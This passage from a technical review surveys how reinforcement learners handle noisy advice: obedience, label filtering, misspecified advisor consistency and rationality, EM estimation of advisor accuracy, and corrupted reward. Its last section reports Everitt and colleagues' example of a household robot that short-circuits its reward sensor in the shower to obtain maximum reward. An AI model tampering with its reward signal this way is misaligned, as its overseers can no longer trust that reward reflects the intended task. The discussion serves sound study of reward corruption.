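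Cruz and colleagues also varied obedience, the probability that the learner follows a piece of advice. Learners that followed a quarter of the advice did better than fully obedient ones when the advisor was poor, and worse when the advisor was good. Cruz and colleagues describe obedience as an effective way to suppress bad advice, but lowering it suppresses good advice at the same rate. Ignoring three pieces of advice in four at random is equivalent to having an advisor who gives advice a quarter as often.

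The same study found that the best performer was not the best advisor. Cruz and colleagues trained 100 programs on the task and picked some with contrasting experience. One, a specialist, usually took the shorter of two routes to a clean table and earned the most reward, 0.11 per episode. Another, a "polymath", had explored both routes about equally and earned −0.004. Learners advised by the specialist did only slightly better than unaided ones, while those advised by the polymath learned faster and earned more. The specialist had never visited some of the states its learners reached, so it had no useful advice there. The comparison used only one advisor of each kind, but the explanation is plausible, and it means an advisor's own score is a poor estimate of C.

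### The ranking of methods depends on accuracy

Knox and Stone had found that feedback helps most when it directly affects the choice of action. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, found that the opposite can be true when the advisor is bad. They compared action biasing, control sharing, reward shaping and Q augmentation, which adds feedback to the Q-values.

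In a pole-balancing task with two actions, an advisor with a C of 0.5 made all four methods worse than ordinary Q-learning, and control sharing never converged. The two methods that act directly on the choice of action did far worse than reward shaping and Q augmentation. But when Yu and colleagues raised the value of a label from 10 to 100, reward shaping and Q augmentation did much worse than before, even with few errors. They reported that reward shaping slightly outperformed Q-learning when C rose from 0.5 to 0.51. With 20 runs per method, such a large change from one percentage point could easily be chance.

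Control sharing did reasonably well in Yu and colleagues' 5×5 Pac-Man at a C of 0.55, the same value at which it collapsed for Griffith and colleagues. But C measures different things in the two studies. Yu and colleagues' advisor gave one action a positive score and all the others a negative one, which amounts to naming a move. An accuracy of 55% is quite informative when the advisor names one move out of four, but barely better than chance when it labels moves right or wrong.

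Yu and colleagues proposed a learner that uses one method per episode and gradually favours whichever earns the most environmental reward. They added ordinary Q-learning to the options and, in the 200th episode, made the other four give wrong guidance. The learner detected the change and adapted. Environmental reward provided an independent check on each method as a whole, but not an estimate of C.

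### Filtering wrong labels

Some learners receive no environmental reward. Deep COACH, for example, trains a neural network from an advisor's labels alone, making an action more likely after a "right" and less likely after a "wrong". *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) tested Deep COACH with a simulated advisor and flipped up to 40% of the labels at random.

With unlimited labels, Deep COACH slowly learned to balance a pole even at 40% noise. Limited to 1,000 labels, it did much worse as noise rose, and its performance deteriorated during training. If "right" counts as +1 and "wrong" as −1, 40% noise reduces the average label on a good action from 1 to 0.2. The average label still has the right sign, but the learner needs many more labels for the errors to cancel out.

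CANDERE-COACH adds a filter. Before training begins, a second network, the classifier, learns from a small set of correct labels to predict whether an action is right or wrong. During training, the algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a batch of past actions with their labels and measures how badly each label fits the classifier's prediction.
2. It keeps the labels that fit best. If the noise rate is 30%, it keeps 70% of the batch.
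3. It takes some of the labels that fit worst and reverses them, since the opposite of a wrong yes-or-no label is correct.
4. It trains both the learner and the classifier on the kept and reversed labels.

Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary Deep COACH on three tasks, with ten runs each.

| Task | Clean examples at 30% noise | Clean examples at 40% noise | Result at 30% noise | Result at 40% noise |
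|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 20 | 25 | Learned well | Learned, but unstably |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 12 | 12 | Beat Deep COACH | Beat Deep COACH |
| Landing a spacecraft | 150 | 150 | Landed successfully | Beat Deep COACH but fell short of the success threshold |

The unfiltered learners received the same amount of clean data, so the clean labels alone do not explain the improvement. The classifier also has to keep learning. On the pole task with 30% noise, a version without label reversal started from 25 clean examples, and about 95% of the labels it kept were eventually correct. When Li and colleagues froze the classifier after its initial training, the figure stayed around 70%, no better than without a filter, because the learner kept reaching states unlike those in the clean set.

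The clean set is small compared with the 1,000 noisy labels allowed on the pole task and the 5,000 for the spacecraft, but it is unusually informative because Li and colleagues used an expert program to find the best action in each sampled state, then labelled that action right and all the others wrong. When they added noise to this set as well, the method still worked on the pole task at 10% and 20% noise but began to fail at 30%. The main claim, that the method copes with 40% noise, therefore depends on having some labels known to be correct. These labels provide the independent check that would otherwise come from environmental reward.

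The method also requires a known noise rate and assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. An advisor who always makes the same mistake in the same situation would be a harder test. If the clean set did not cover that situation, the classifier could learn the mistake and start rejecting correct labels. Li and colleagues leave human advisors, and errors that are more likely on some labels than others, to future work.

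### Deep learners since 2025

Recent experiments do not show a single accuracy below which advice stops being useful. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) trained an agent in a simple grid world using written comments on whether to keep or change each action. Training remained effective when only 70% of the comments were correct. The paper attributes this to a term in the training loss that limits how much each update can change the policy. The term loosely resembles the cap on each label's loss in Deep Policy Shaping, but it does not require an estimate of C.

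In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), learners trained on noisy feedback often did surprisingly well, though noise did less harm with the simulated robots Hopper and HalfCheetah than with Swimmer. For one type of feedback, noise even improved Swimmer's performance, which the paper attributes to a regularising effect. With only three runs per noise level, chance is at least as likely an explanation. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) found the more expected result that convergence slowed as noise increased.

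The type of error an advisor makes matters as much as the error rate. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a method that is resilient to noisy ratings, but the noise it tested moves a rating only one step up or down the scale. The simulated advisors in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) name the worst available action whenever they are wrong. An advisor with 80% accuracy would therefore make much more severe errors in the second experiment than in the first.

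Storing advice for later use can multiply the effect of an error. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, trained a simulated four-legged robot that saves each piece of advice and reuses it in similar situations. The robot reused stored advice about 120,000 times on average during training. This sped up early learning, but when Liang and Cruz reduced the advisor's accuracy from 100% to 90%, the method was sensitive to the errors, like other interactive methods. The method averages up to five similar pieces of advice and rejects them if they differ too much, but it cannot detect errors when the pieces agree.

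Feedback decoded from brain signals contains errors that arise naturally rather than being set by an experimenter. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) used recordings from twelve people watching a robot to train programs that estimate whether the observer has noticed a mistake. The programs' output was then added to the reward of a simulated robot arm. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without this feedback, 37% with a feedback weight of 0.3, and 14% with a weight of 0.5. These rates varied widely, so 0.3 is not a precise optimum, but the pattern matches Griffith and colleagues' finding that a fixed weight can make useful feedback harmful.

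At a weight of 0.3, feedback from nearly all twelve people sped up learning, including some whose signals were only moderately easy to decode. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) likewise found that decoders could provide useful rewards even though some were only slightly more accurate than chance. In Kim and colleagues' system, a reading close to 50% adds almost nothing to the reward, so the decoder's least certain judgements do little harm.

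*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) observes that existing methods for using action suggestions typically assume the advisor's quality is known and does not change. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), which treats an automated judge of completed tasks as a noisy source of reward, cites work that gives false approvals and false rejections separate error rates. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that the chance of error also varies between examples, because people agree on obvious failures far more often than on close calls.

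## What happens when the assumed consistency is wrong

Advise needs a value for C before the advisor has labelled anything, so in practice the designer has to guess one. Each label ought to shift the learner's log-odds by ln(C/(1−C)), but with a guess of Ĉ it shifts them by ln(Ĉ/(1−Ĉ)). The learner's belief is therefore too strong or too weak by the factor

k = ln(Ĉ/(1−Ĉ)) / ln(C/(1−C))

and its odds are the correct odds raised to the power k. Suppose C is 0.55, Ĉ is 0.8, and a move has three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. The labels justify odds of 1.83 to 1 that the move is optimal, a probability of 64.6%. Since k is 6.9, the learner arrives at odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

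The table gives the belief after the same surplus of three "right" labels for other combinations, using the one-move formula.

| True C | Assumed Ĉ | k | Correct belief | Learner's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 98.5% | 64.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 3.3 | 98.5% | 99.9999% |
| 0.55 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 64.6% | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | undefined | 50% | 98.5% |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | −6.9 | 35.4% | 98.5% |
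| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

A designer who guesses Ĉ by intuition may err in a predictable direction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people treat weak signals as more precise than they are and strong signals as less precise. If this also applies to judging advisors, the guess will be too high for a poor advisor and too low for a good one.

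### Which side of 0.5

Whether the learner eventually recovers depends on the sign of k. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (2019), an economics paper, uses Berk's general result from 1966 that a Bayesian with a wrong model ends up believing whichever hypothesis fits the data best. With Ĉ at 0.8, the learner expects 80% of the labels on an optimal move to be "right", and 20% of those on a bad one. It eventually judges the move optimal or bad according to which percentage is closer to the share of "right" labels it receives.

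If a learner assumes C is 0.8 but the true value is 0.55, an optimal move gets 55% "right" labels. This is closer to the 80% the learner expects for an optimal move than to the 20% it expects for any other, so it eventually reaches the correct answer, but it can make confident mistakes first. If the advisor keeps labelling an optimal move, there is a 55% chance that "wrong" labels will at some point outnumber "right" ones by three, and the learner will then put the probability that the move is bad at 98.5%. If C really were 0.8, that chance would be 1.6%. A learner that underestimates C but still assumes a value above 0.5 learns more slowly instead. When C is 0.8, a learner that assumes the correct value needs about five labels on average to reach at least 95% confidence about a move, while one that assumes 0.55 needs about 25.

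If C is exactly 0.5, both hypotheses fit equally badly, so the learner's confidence fluctuates at random and never settles. After 100 labels on one move, there is a 76% chance that one kind of label outnumbers the other by at least four. With Ĉ at 0.8, the learner then assigns a probability of at least 99.6% to one answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong.

If C and Ĉ are on opposite sides of 0.5, more feedback makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. With C at 0.2 and Ĉ at 0.8, twenty labels on a move will include, on average, twelve more wrong labels than right ones, which leads the learner to give the wrong answer odds of about 17 million to one. An advisor with a C of 0.45, barely worse than a coin flip, has the same effect more slowly.

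These results concern labels alone. A learner that also receives reward may be able to overrule them.

### When overestimating helped

Griffith and colleagues tested wrong values of Ĉ in their small Pac-Man and Frogger games. The simulated advisor commented on half of the learner's moves and had a true C of 0.8, while the learner assumed 1.0, 0.8 or 0.55.

The learner lost most of the benefit of the advice when it assumed a consistency of 0.55, as a k of 0.14 would predict. More surprisingly, it improved faster when it assumed 1.0 than when it assumed the true value. Griffith and colleagues recommend setting the assumed consistency, Ĉ, to the closest overestimate of the true consistency, C. They also warn that an overestimate can lead to a suboptimal policy, especially if feedback is very infrequent.

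Exaggerating the evidence should not improve a learner's beliefs, so the gain probably comes from how the learner acts on them. Advise chooses each move with the probability that the move is best. Suppose one of four moves has a single "right" label, Ĉ is 0.8 and the learner has no other evidence. The labelled move has a 57% chance of being best, so the learner takes it 57% of the time. Overall, the learner picks the best move only 39% of the time, compared with 57% if it always took the labelled one. Raising Ĉ makes the learner take the labelled move more often, which helps when the advice is good and a bad step can lose 500 points. A higher Ĉ may also have offset the overconfidence of Bayesian Q-learning.

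The formula breaks down when Ĉ is exactly 1, but just below that value the learner nearly always takes the move with the largest surplus of "right" labels. With C at 0.8, the majority of five labels on a move is correct 94% of the time. The learner also tends to recover from mistaken labels. If the advisor wrongly praises a bad move, the learner repeats it, and the next label will probably be "wrong". When the advisor comments on half of all moves, that label arrives after two tries on average. If the advisor commented on only one move in a hundred, the learner would repeat the mistake about 100 times first. This is the reason for the warning about infrequent feedback.

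The experiment gives only limited support for the recommendation. It tested one true value of C, well above 0.5, and all the assumed values were also above 0.5. The simulated errors were also independent, so a second label could correct the first, but this wouldn't happen with a person who keeps repeating the same mistake.

### One fixed value for very different advisors

Yamagata and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, kept Ĉ at 0.8 and varied the true C. They used a 5×5 Pac-Man board and an advisor that commented on a fifth of moves, and averaged the results over 200 trials of 2,000 episodes. They report that a wrong Ĉ had a "severe impact" on performance. The learners described earlier avoided this by using expectation-maximisation to estimate C during training.

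The learners with the fixed value did receive reward, but their settings show how persistent bad advice can outweigh it. The learner's own policy came from ordinary Q-learning, with each move's probability proportional to exp(Q/1.5). When this is multiplied by the feedback policy with Ĉ at 0.8, each surplus label has the same effect as about two points of Q-value. If a learner visits a state once per episode and keeps making a bad move there, an advisor whose C is 0.2 will give it about 400 labels over the whole run, with about 240 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. That surplus has the same effect as about 500 points of Q-value, which equals the reward for clearing the board. With more labels the surplus could outweigh any Q-value, because Q-values are limited by the reward available in the game.

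Yamagata and colleagues also tested a group of eight advisors whose true C values were spread uniformly from 0.2 to 0.9. If the values were evenly spaced, the advisors' labels were right 55% of the time on average. Fixing Ĉ at 0.8 for every advisor gives the labels almost seven times the weight that their average accuracy justifies. Learners that estimated a separate C for each advisor clearly outperformed both the fixed version and ordinary Q-learning.

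The word "closest" in Griffith and colleagues' recommendation is important, because an assumed C of 0.8 is technically an overestimate for an advisor whose true C is 0.2.

### Learners with no reward to check against

The opposite recommendation comes from Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Their learner receives no reward from the environment. It observes a person's choices and tries to infer which reward function the person has in mind, on the assumption that people usually choose better options but sometimes slip. If the person compares routes A and B, with total rewards r(A) and r(B), the model is

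P(person prefers A) = exp(β·r(A)) / (exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B)))

The rationality coefficient β is 0 for someone who chooses at random and approaches infinity as their choices become perfect. If option A is better than option B by d, the log-odds of choosing A are βd. So β acts like the log-odds weight in Advise, except that people become more accurate as d increases. When d is 1, a person with a β of 0.2 is right 55% of the time, and one with a β of 1.39 is right 80%. A learner that assumes β̂ instead of the true β exaggerates the evidence by a factor of β̂/β, and this ratio corresponds to k.

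Ghosal and colleagues tested this on 10×10 boards with squares of four colours and a hidden reward for each colour. The learner received only five pieces of feedback from a simulated person. All five were either demonstrations of a route, comparisons between routes, or emergency stops, in which the person chose where to halt the robot. The learner then acted on the reward function it had inferred. Learners used a default β̂ of 1, the true β, or a fitted value. To fit β̂, the experimenters gave the simulated person four known reward functions, collected five responses for each, and found the value that made those responses most likely.

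When feedback was very noisy, the learner using the default rationality value did much worse than the one using a fitted value, which did about as well as the one given the true value. When the person was more rational than the default assumed, the error did little harm to the learner's behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer without an accurate estimate should underestimate the person's rationality rather than overestimate it.

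They first consider a person who never makes mistakes. The true reward function then fits the person's choices at least as well as any other, whatever β̂ is. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability that the learner assigns to that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as β̂ rises, so one mistake can practically rule out the true reward function when β̂ is high. For example, if the chosen route is worse by 1, that probability is 27% when β̂ is 1 and about 0.005% when β̂ is 10.

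The argument for low values has a limit, however, because at a β̂ of 0 every reward function fits equally well and the learner learns nothing. Ghosal and colleagues also found that underestimating β made the inferred reward values less accurate, even when the resulting behaviour was good.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar asymmetry in work by Milli and Dragan. Some people give feedback for solving the task, while others choose feedback that they think will help the learner. A learner that wrongly assumed its advisor was teaching always did worse than one that made the opposite mistake.

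A lower β̂ can also partly compensate for systematic errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who cared too little about the future and too much about the most intense moments of a route. On a scale where 0 is the best behaviour and 1 is random behaviour, the average loss was 0.37 with the default β̂, 0.11 with a fitted β̂, and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β̂ did not help when the person was too optimistic about where moves would lead.

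Underestimating β is riskier when the learner chooses which questions to ask. In one simulation, the person was very good at comparisons (β = 10) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). The learner used the default of 1 for both, so it undervalued the comparisons it should have requested. Using the correct β was especially important for choosing questions in this case, but it mattered more for interpreting answers when the default was too high for every type of feedback.

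In a follow-up study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. A fitted β̂ improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. Fitting β̂ requires people to act as if they held a reward function the experimenter has given them, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult outside the laboratory.

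According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods for learning a reward function from human preferences still use one fixed β to represent the overall noise in the feedback. The paper proposes adjusting β so that the learner gives less weight to comparisons that probably reflect a bias.

### Why the recommendations differ

Griffith and colleagues' learner can compare the advice with the rewards it earns. With Ĉ set to 0.8, three mistaken labels favour a bad move by 64 to 1, but enough experience of reward can still outweigh them. Ghosal and colleagues' learner has no such independent check, because it is trying to learn the reward function itself.

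The amount of feedback also differs. An advisor who comments on half of all moves for 300 episodes gives the learner many chances to correct an early mistake, whereas a learner with five answers has almost none. With unlimited data, a wrong β can even be harmless. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that if a learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action, any positive β̂ leads to a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. If β̂ is ten times too high, the learner infers reward differences ten times too small, but their order is unchanged. Ghosal and colleagues' learner could not compensate in this way because all its candidate reward functions had the same overall size. More data might therefore have reduced the harm without removing it.

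This tolerance has limits. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a model of a perfectly optimal person, the counterpart of setting Ĉ to 1, tolerates no misspecification. The 2024 paper adds that even a noisy model can fail badly if its discount factor is off by any amount.

The harm from overconfidence also depends on the advisor's true accuracy. When C is 0.8, even a simple majority vote soon becomes reliable, so overconfidence does little harm. When C is 0.55, a majority of five labels is correct only 59% of the time, and a learner that assumes 0.8 will often be confident and wrong. Ghosal and colleagues found the greatest harm in this range, where the person's choices were close to random.

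A low guess is safe only if it stays on the correct side of 0.5. If an advisor's C is 0.55, assuming 0.45 reverses the meaning of every label. This reversal cannot happen in Ghosal and colleagues' model, because β is never negative. In Advise, the cautious choice is a value closer to 0.5, so for an advisor with a C of 0.2 it is a higher number, such as 0.4. The designer still needs an independent check to know which side of 0.5 the advisor is on.

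## Estimating consistency while learning

A learner can estimate C from the labels as they arrive instead of guessing it. The difficulty depends on whether anything besides the advisor can show which labels were correct.

### Counting checked labels

If the designer knows the best move on every square and marks each of the advisor's labels correct or incorrect, estimating C is like estimating the bias of a coin. The standard Bayesian method starts with a Beta(a, b) distribution, which represents belief about C over the range 0 to 1 and has mean a/(a+b). Each correct label adds 1 to a, and each incorrect label adds 1 to b.

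Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, all values of C are equally likely. If 11 of the first 20 labels are correct, the posterior is Beta(12, 10), which has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.10. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) starts from Beta(90, 10), which has the same effect as 100 earlier labels, 90 of them correct. The same 20 labels would lower its mean only from 0.90 to 0.84.

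Some recent systems for language models can count in this way because a program checks the answers. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) studies distillation, in which one language model learns from another. The advising model attempts each prompt several times, a verifier marks the attempts, and the share marked correct estimates the advisor's reliability on that prompt. The learner uses the advice only if the estimate reaches a threshold. The paper reports that this coarse decision is enough and that the prompts don't need to be ranked precisely.

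*BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) estimates how reliable an advisor is on a particular kind of question. A language model consults other models, and a Bayesian regression uses the consulting model's internal representation of the question and answer to predict whether each answer is correct. Every advisor starts with a 0.5 estimated probability of being correct. With only a constant as input and a standard prior, the estimate would rise to 0.66 after one correct answer and 0.72 after two, then fall to 0.59 if an error followed. A Beta(1, 1) prior would give 0.67, 0.75 and 0.60. In the full method, a correct answer mostly affects the estimates for similar questions.

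The regression also estimates how well the consulting model would do alone, and the model consults only when the regression predicts that consulting will help. In one test on harder questions, Feng and colleagues replaced all the advisors' answers with misleading ones. The model Qwen3-14B scored 50.6% with ordinary consultation, 66.5% without consultation, and 68.6% with the reliability estimates. With the estimates, it consulted on 21% of questions, compared with 90% when no answers were replaced.

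### Estimating C without knowing the right action

A reinforcement learner can rarely check an advisor's labels directly because it does not yet know the best moves. *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez et al., 2019) extends Advise to estimate C without this knowledge, using expectation-maximisation. The method alternates between estimating how likely each move is to be optimal and using those estimates to update its estimate of C.

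For each state and action, a hidden variable is 1 if the action is optimal and 0 if it is not. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels on the action, and Δ the difference h⁺ − h⁻. The expectation step, or E-step, calculates the probability P₁ that the action is optimal:

P₁ = π_R · C^Δ / (π_R · C^Δ + (1−π_R) · (1−C)^Δ)

This is the one-move formula from Advise, with the learner's own policy π_R in place of equal starting odds. The probability that the action is not optimal, P₀, is 1 − P₁. The maximisation step, or M-step, then re-estimates C:

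C = (P₁h⁺ + P₀h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻)

An action's "right" labels are correct if the action is optimal, and its "wrong" labels are correct if it is not. The M-step weights these two cases by their probabilities. The algorithm starts with C at 0.5 and repeats the E-step and M-step until C stops changing.

Suppose an action has eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones, and the learner's own policy gives it a probability of 0.7. In the first round C is 0.5, so the labels carry no weight and P₁ is simply 0.7. The M-step gives (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2)/10, or 0.62. Now the labels carry some weight, and the estimate soon settles:

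| Round | C before | P₁ | C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.978 | 0.787 |
| 3 | 0.787 | 0.9998 | 0.800 |

An estimate from one action is unreliable when labels are few. With a single "right" label and the same π_R, repeated rounds push C all the way to 1. The algorithm therefore averages over the state-action pairs the learner visits, updating a running value each time:

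C ← C + α(C(s,a) − C)

Here C(s,a) is the estimate from the current pair and α is a step size. Advise uses the running average to weight the labels.

The same group's later paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, derives a step size that gives more weight to better-supported estimates:

α = λ(s,a) / (λ(s,a) + λ)

λ(s,a) is a rough measure of the precision of the new estimate, and λ is the precision accumulated so far. To get λ(s,a), the learner adds up the absolute Q-values of all the actions in the state and multiplies the total by the number of labels there. If λ(s,a) is 200 and λ is 600, α is 0.25, so an estimate of 0.8 moves a running average of 0.5 to 0.575.

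After each update, λ becomes λ(s,a) + 0.98λ. Without the decay factor of 0.98, λ would keep growing and the average would eventually stop responding to new estimates. If the estimates are equally precise, the decay makes α settle at about 0.02 and halves the influence of an old estimate every 34 updates. The learner can then adapt to changes in the advisor's accuracy, but only slowly, because each new C(s,a) still uses every label the action has received.

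### The same labels fit C and 1−C

The result depends heavily on π_R. If the learner's own policy had given the action in the example a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.7, the same ten labels would have produced estimates of 0.38, 0.213 and 0.200. The learner would have concluded that the action was bad and the advisor usually wrong.

Because the algorithm starts at a C of 0.5, its rounds can only strengthen the learner's existing estimate of an action. Whatever the labels are, P₁ never falls if π_R is above 0.5 and never rises if π_R is below 0.5. When the labels are lopsided, as here, C(s,a) ends up close to the share of labels that agree with the learner's estimate. The labels can change the learner's behaviour only afterwards, when Advise applies the averaged C.

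A better algorithm could not resolve this ambiguity from labels alone. For example, a state might have two actions, left and right, exactly one of which is optimal. The advisor has labelled each action 50 times, calling left optimal 40 times and right optimal 10 times. If left is optimal, 80 of the 100 labels are correct, which fits a C of 0.8. If right is optimal, 20 are correct, which fits a C of 0.2. Both explanations give the labels the same probability, 0.8⁸⁰ × 0.2²⁰, and more labels in the same proportions would not distinguish them.

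Adding more states of this kind doesn't help either, because swapping the optimal action in every state and replacing C with 1−C leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But if C is the same in every state, there are only two explanations for the whole task, so reliable evidence about the optimal action in one state also identifies it in the others.

The symmetry disappears when exactly one of four actions is optimal. An advisor with a C of 0.8 will mostly praise one action and criticise three, and a C of 0.2 could explain this only if three actions were optimal. The later version of the algorithm uses some of this information, because its E-step also takes account of the labels on the other actions. The argument fails if the number of optimal actions is unknown. On a grid-world square with two optimal moves, an advisor who praises two moves and criticises two could be reliable or reversed.

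### Evidence that can break the tie

Yamagata and colleagues' algorithm uses environmental reward, through π_R, to break the tie. If a move that the advisor criticises keeps leading to high rewards, π_R for that move rises and the estimate of C falls. In the 5×5 Pac-Man simulations, advisors with a true C of 0.2 and 0.8 were about equally useful once the learner estimated C. The paper reports that learning was nearly as fast as when the learner knew the true C.

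Erskine and colleagues obtained a similar result in Pac-Man with true values of C of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, averaging results over 50 trials of 1,000 episodes. Learners that estimated C did well at every value, while learners that always assumed 0.8 did poorly when the true value was different. The best result came from a learner that assumed 0.8 when the true value was 0.8, so estimating C works less well than using its true value when the designer already knows it.

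The method combines the Beta distribution with the E-step by counting labels fractionally. A "right" label on an action with a 0.7 chance of being optimal adds 0.7 to the count of correct labels and 0.3 to the incorrect count. The listed prior, Beta(90, 10), gives almost no probability to consistency below 0.5, yet the learner handled advisors at 0.4 and 0.2. This suggests that the rewards and labels together outweighed the prior, at least with a simulated advisor whose errors were independent.

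The 2019 experiment used advisors whose errors came from real sensors. Every five seconds, a wristband chose between a less and a more resource-intensive way of processing its motion data to recognise its wearer's activity. The advisors were two programs that each compared their own results with the wristband's. One used infrared motion sensors and the other used cameras. On recordings of ten people, the learner with advice improved faster than ordinary Q-learning and reached a higher reward. This setting was hard for the estimator because there were only two actions and the reward for all 240 choices in an episode came at the end.

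A learner can also use reward to judge advice without estimating C. In *Ask-AC* (2022), asking for advice is an action, and the learner asks less often if asking does not increase its reward. With a simulated advisor that sometimes named a random action, the method did at least as well as its baseline whenever advice was more than 40% accurate. But if an advisor is reliably wrong, the learner can only learn to stop asking, whereas an estimate of C would let it reverse the labels.

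Checking the advisor against the reward assumes that the reward measures the right thing, that the learner has enough experience of it, and that the advisor does not label moves by watching the score.

A prior belief that advisors are usually right needs no extra data. However, labels alone cannot correct it in a two-action state, because they fit a mostly right advisor and a mostly wrong one equally well. If the learner initially considers a C of 0.8 nine times as likely as 0.2, the odds will still be nine to one after any number of labels. The prior works for most honest advisors, but it gives the wrong answer for an advisor whose buttons are reversed.

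The designer can instead include test questions, which are states where the designer already knows the best action. Each answer changes the odds between a C of 0.8 and a C of 0.2 by a factor of four, so a few questions are usually enough to choose between them. The clean examples that Li and colleagues gave CANDERE-COACH served a similar purpose. This approach assumes that the advisor is as accurate on the test questions as elsewhere. Designers are most likely to know the answers in easy states, where advisors also make fewer mistakes, so the estimate of C will tend to be too high.

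### Poor early values

At the start of training, reward is a weak check because the learner has had little of it. The learner judges the advisor by comparing labels with its own opinions, and many of those opinions are wrong. Let q be the probability that the learner is correct about whether a move is optimal. If its errors are independent of the advisor's, a label agrees with its opinion with probability

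qC + (1−q)(1−C)

The estimate of C tends towards this rate of agreement when there are many labels on each move.

| q | Advisor with C = 0.9 | Advisor with C = 0.5 | Advisor with C = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

When q is 0.4, the good advisor seems worse than chance and the bad one seems better than chance. Once q exceeds 0.5, both estimates are on the correct side of 0.5, but they stay too close to it until the learner knows the task well and needs the advisor less.

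Early experience can easily make q low. In the bottom right square of the grid world, going up was the best move, but the robot's own policy gave it a probability of only 0.1. If the advisor correctly labelled that move "right" twice, C(s,a) would be 0. If enough estimates like this pulled the average below 0.5, Advise would start treating praise as criticism. The robot would then avoid the moves whose rewards could have corrected the estimate.

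Good advice can temporarily lower the estimate of an advisor's consistency. A new learner with four possible moves gives each a probability of 0.25, so the 2019 algorithm treats every move as probably bad, which is correct for three of the four. If the learner tries all four equally often, an advisor with a C of 0.8 gets an average estimate of about 0.65 once each move has plenty of labels. But if the advice leads the learner to choose the best move more than half the time before π_R rates that move as probably good, the algorithm will be wrong about most of the moves the learner makes, and the estimate will fall below 0.5.

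The adaptive step size reduces these problems by giving little weight to states where the Q-values are still near zero. It works only if the values start at or near zero, as the 2021 paper notes. The size of a Q-value is also a poor measure of its accuracy. A state that looks very bad because of early mistakes will get more weight than one the learner correctly values at zero. In the paper's simulations the estimates did converge to the true values, but the learner had 2,000 episodes and a correct reward.

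### When the reward is also unreliable

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what a learner can achieve if the reward it observes may differ from the true one. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The paper describes such errors with a corruption function, which maps a state and its true reward to the observed reward.

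The measure of performance is regret, the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true situation. If there are finitely many states, the possible rewards are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and every true reward function and corruption function is possible, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the worst policy's worst-case regret.

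The proof pairs each possible world with another in which a state's true reward is 1−r instead of r, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards are identical. The learner cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps. Over 100 steps, a policy that earns 80 in one world earns 20 in the other. If the best possible total is 100 in each world, the policy's regrets are 20 and 80. Any policy's two regrets add up to 100, so they cannot both be below 50.

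This is the same problem as the swap between C and 1−C, but with reward as the unreliable signal. Reward can therefore serve as an independent check on an advisor only if the designer has some reason to trust it. The theorem allows corruption so extreme that observed reward has no connection with true reward. Designers can usually rule out much of that corruption, so the theorem does not show that learning from imperfect reward is impossible in practice.

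Some apparently strong restrictions on the environment still do not ensure that a learner finds high true reward. Everitt and colleagues constructed a set of worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, the learner can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. A Bayesian learner that knows rewards may be corrupt, and treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, can still settle permanently in a state with the lowest true reward. With ten states that could be corrupt, its worst-case regret approaches 0.9 per step. The result holds if the learner's prior makes it favour one state after it has seen all the observed rewards, and nearly all priors do this in at least one of these worlds.

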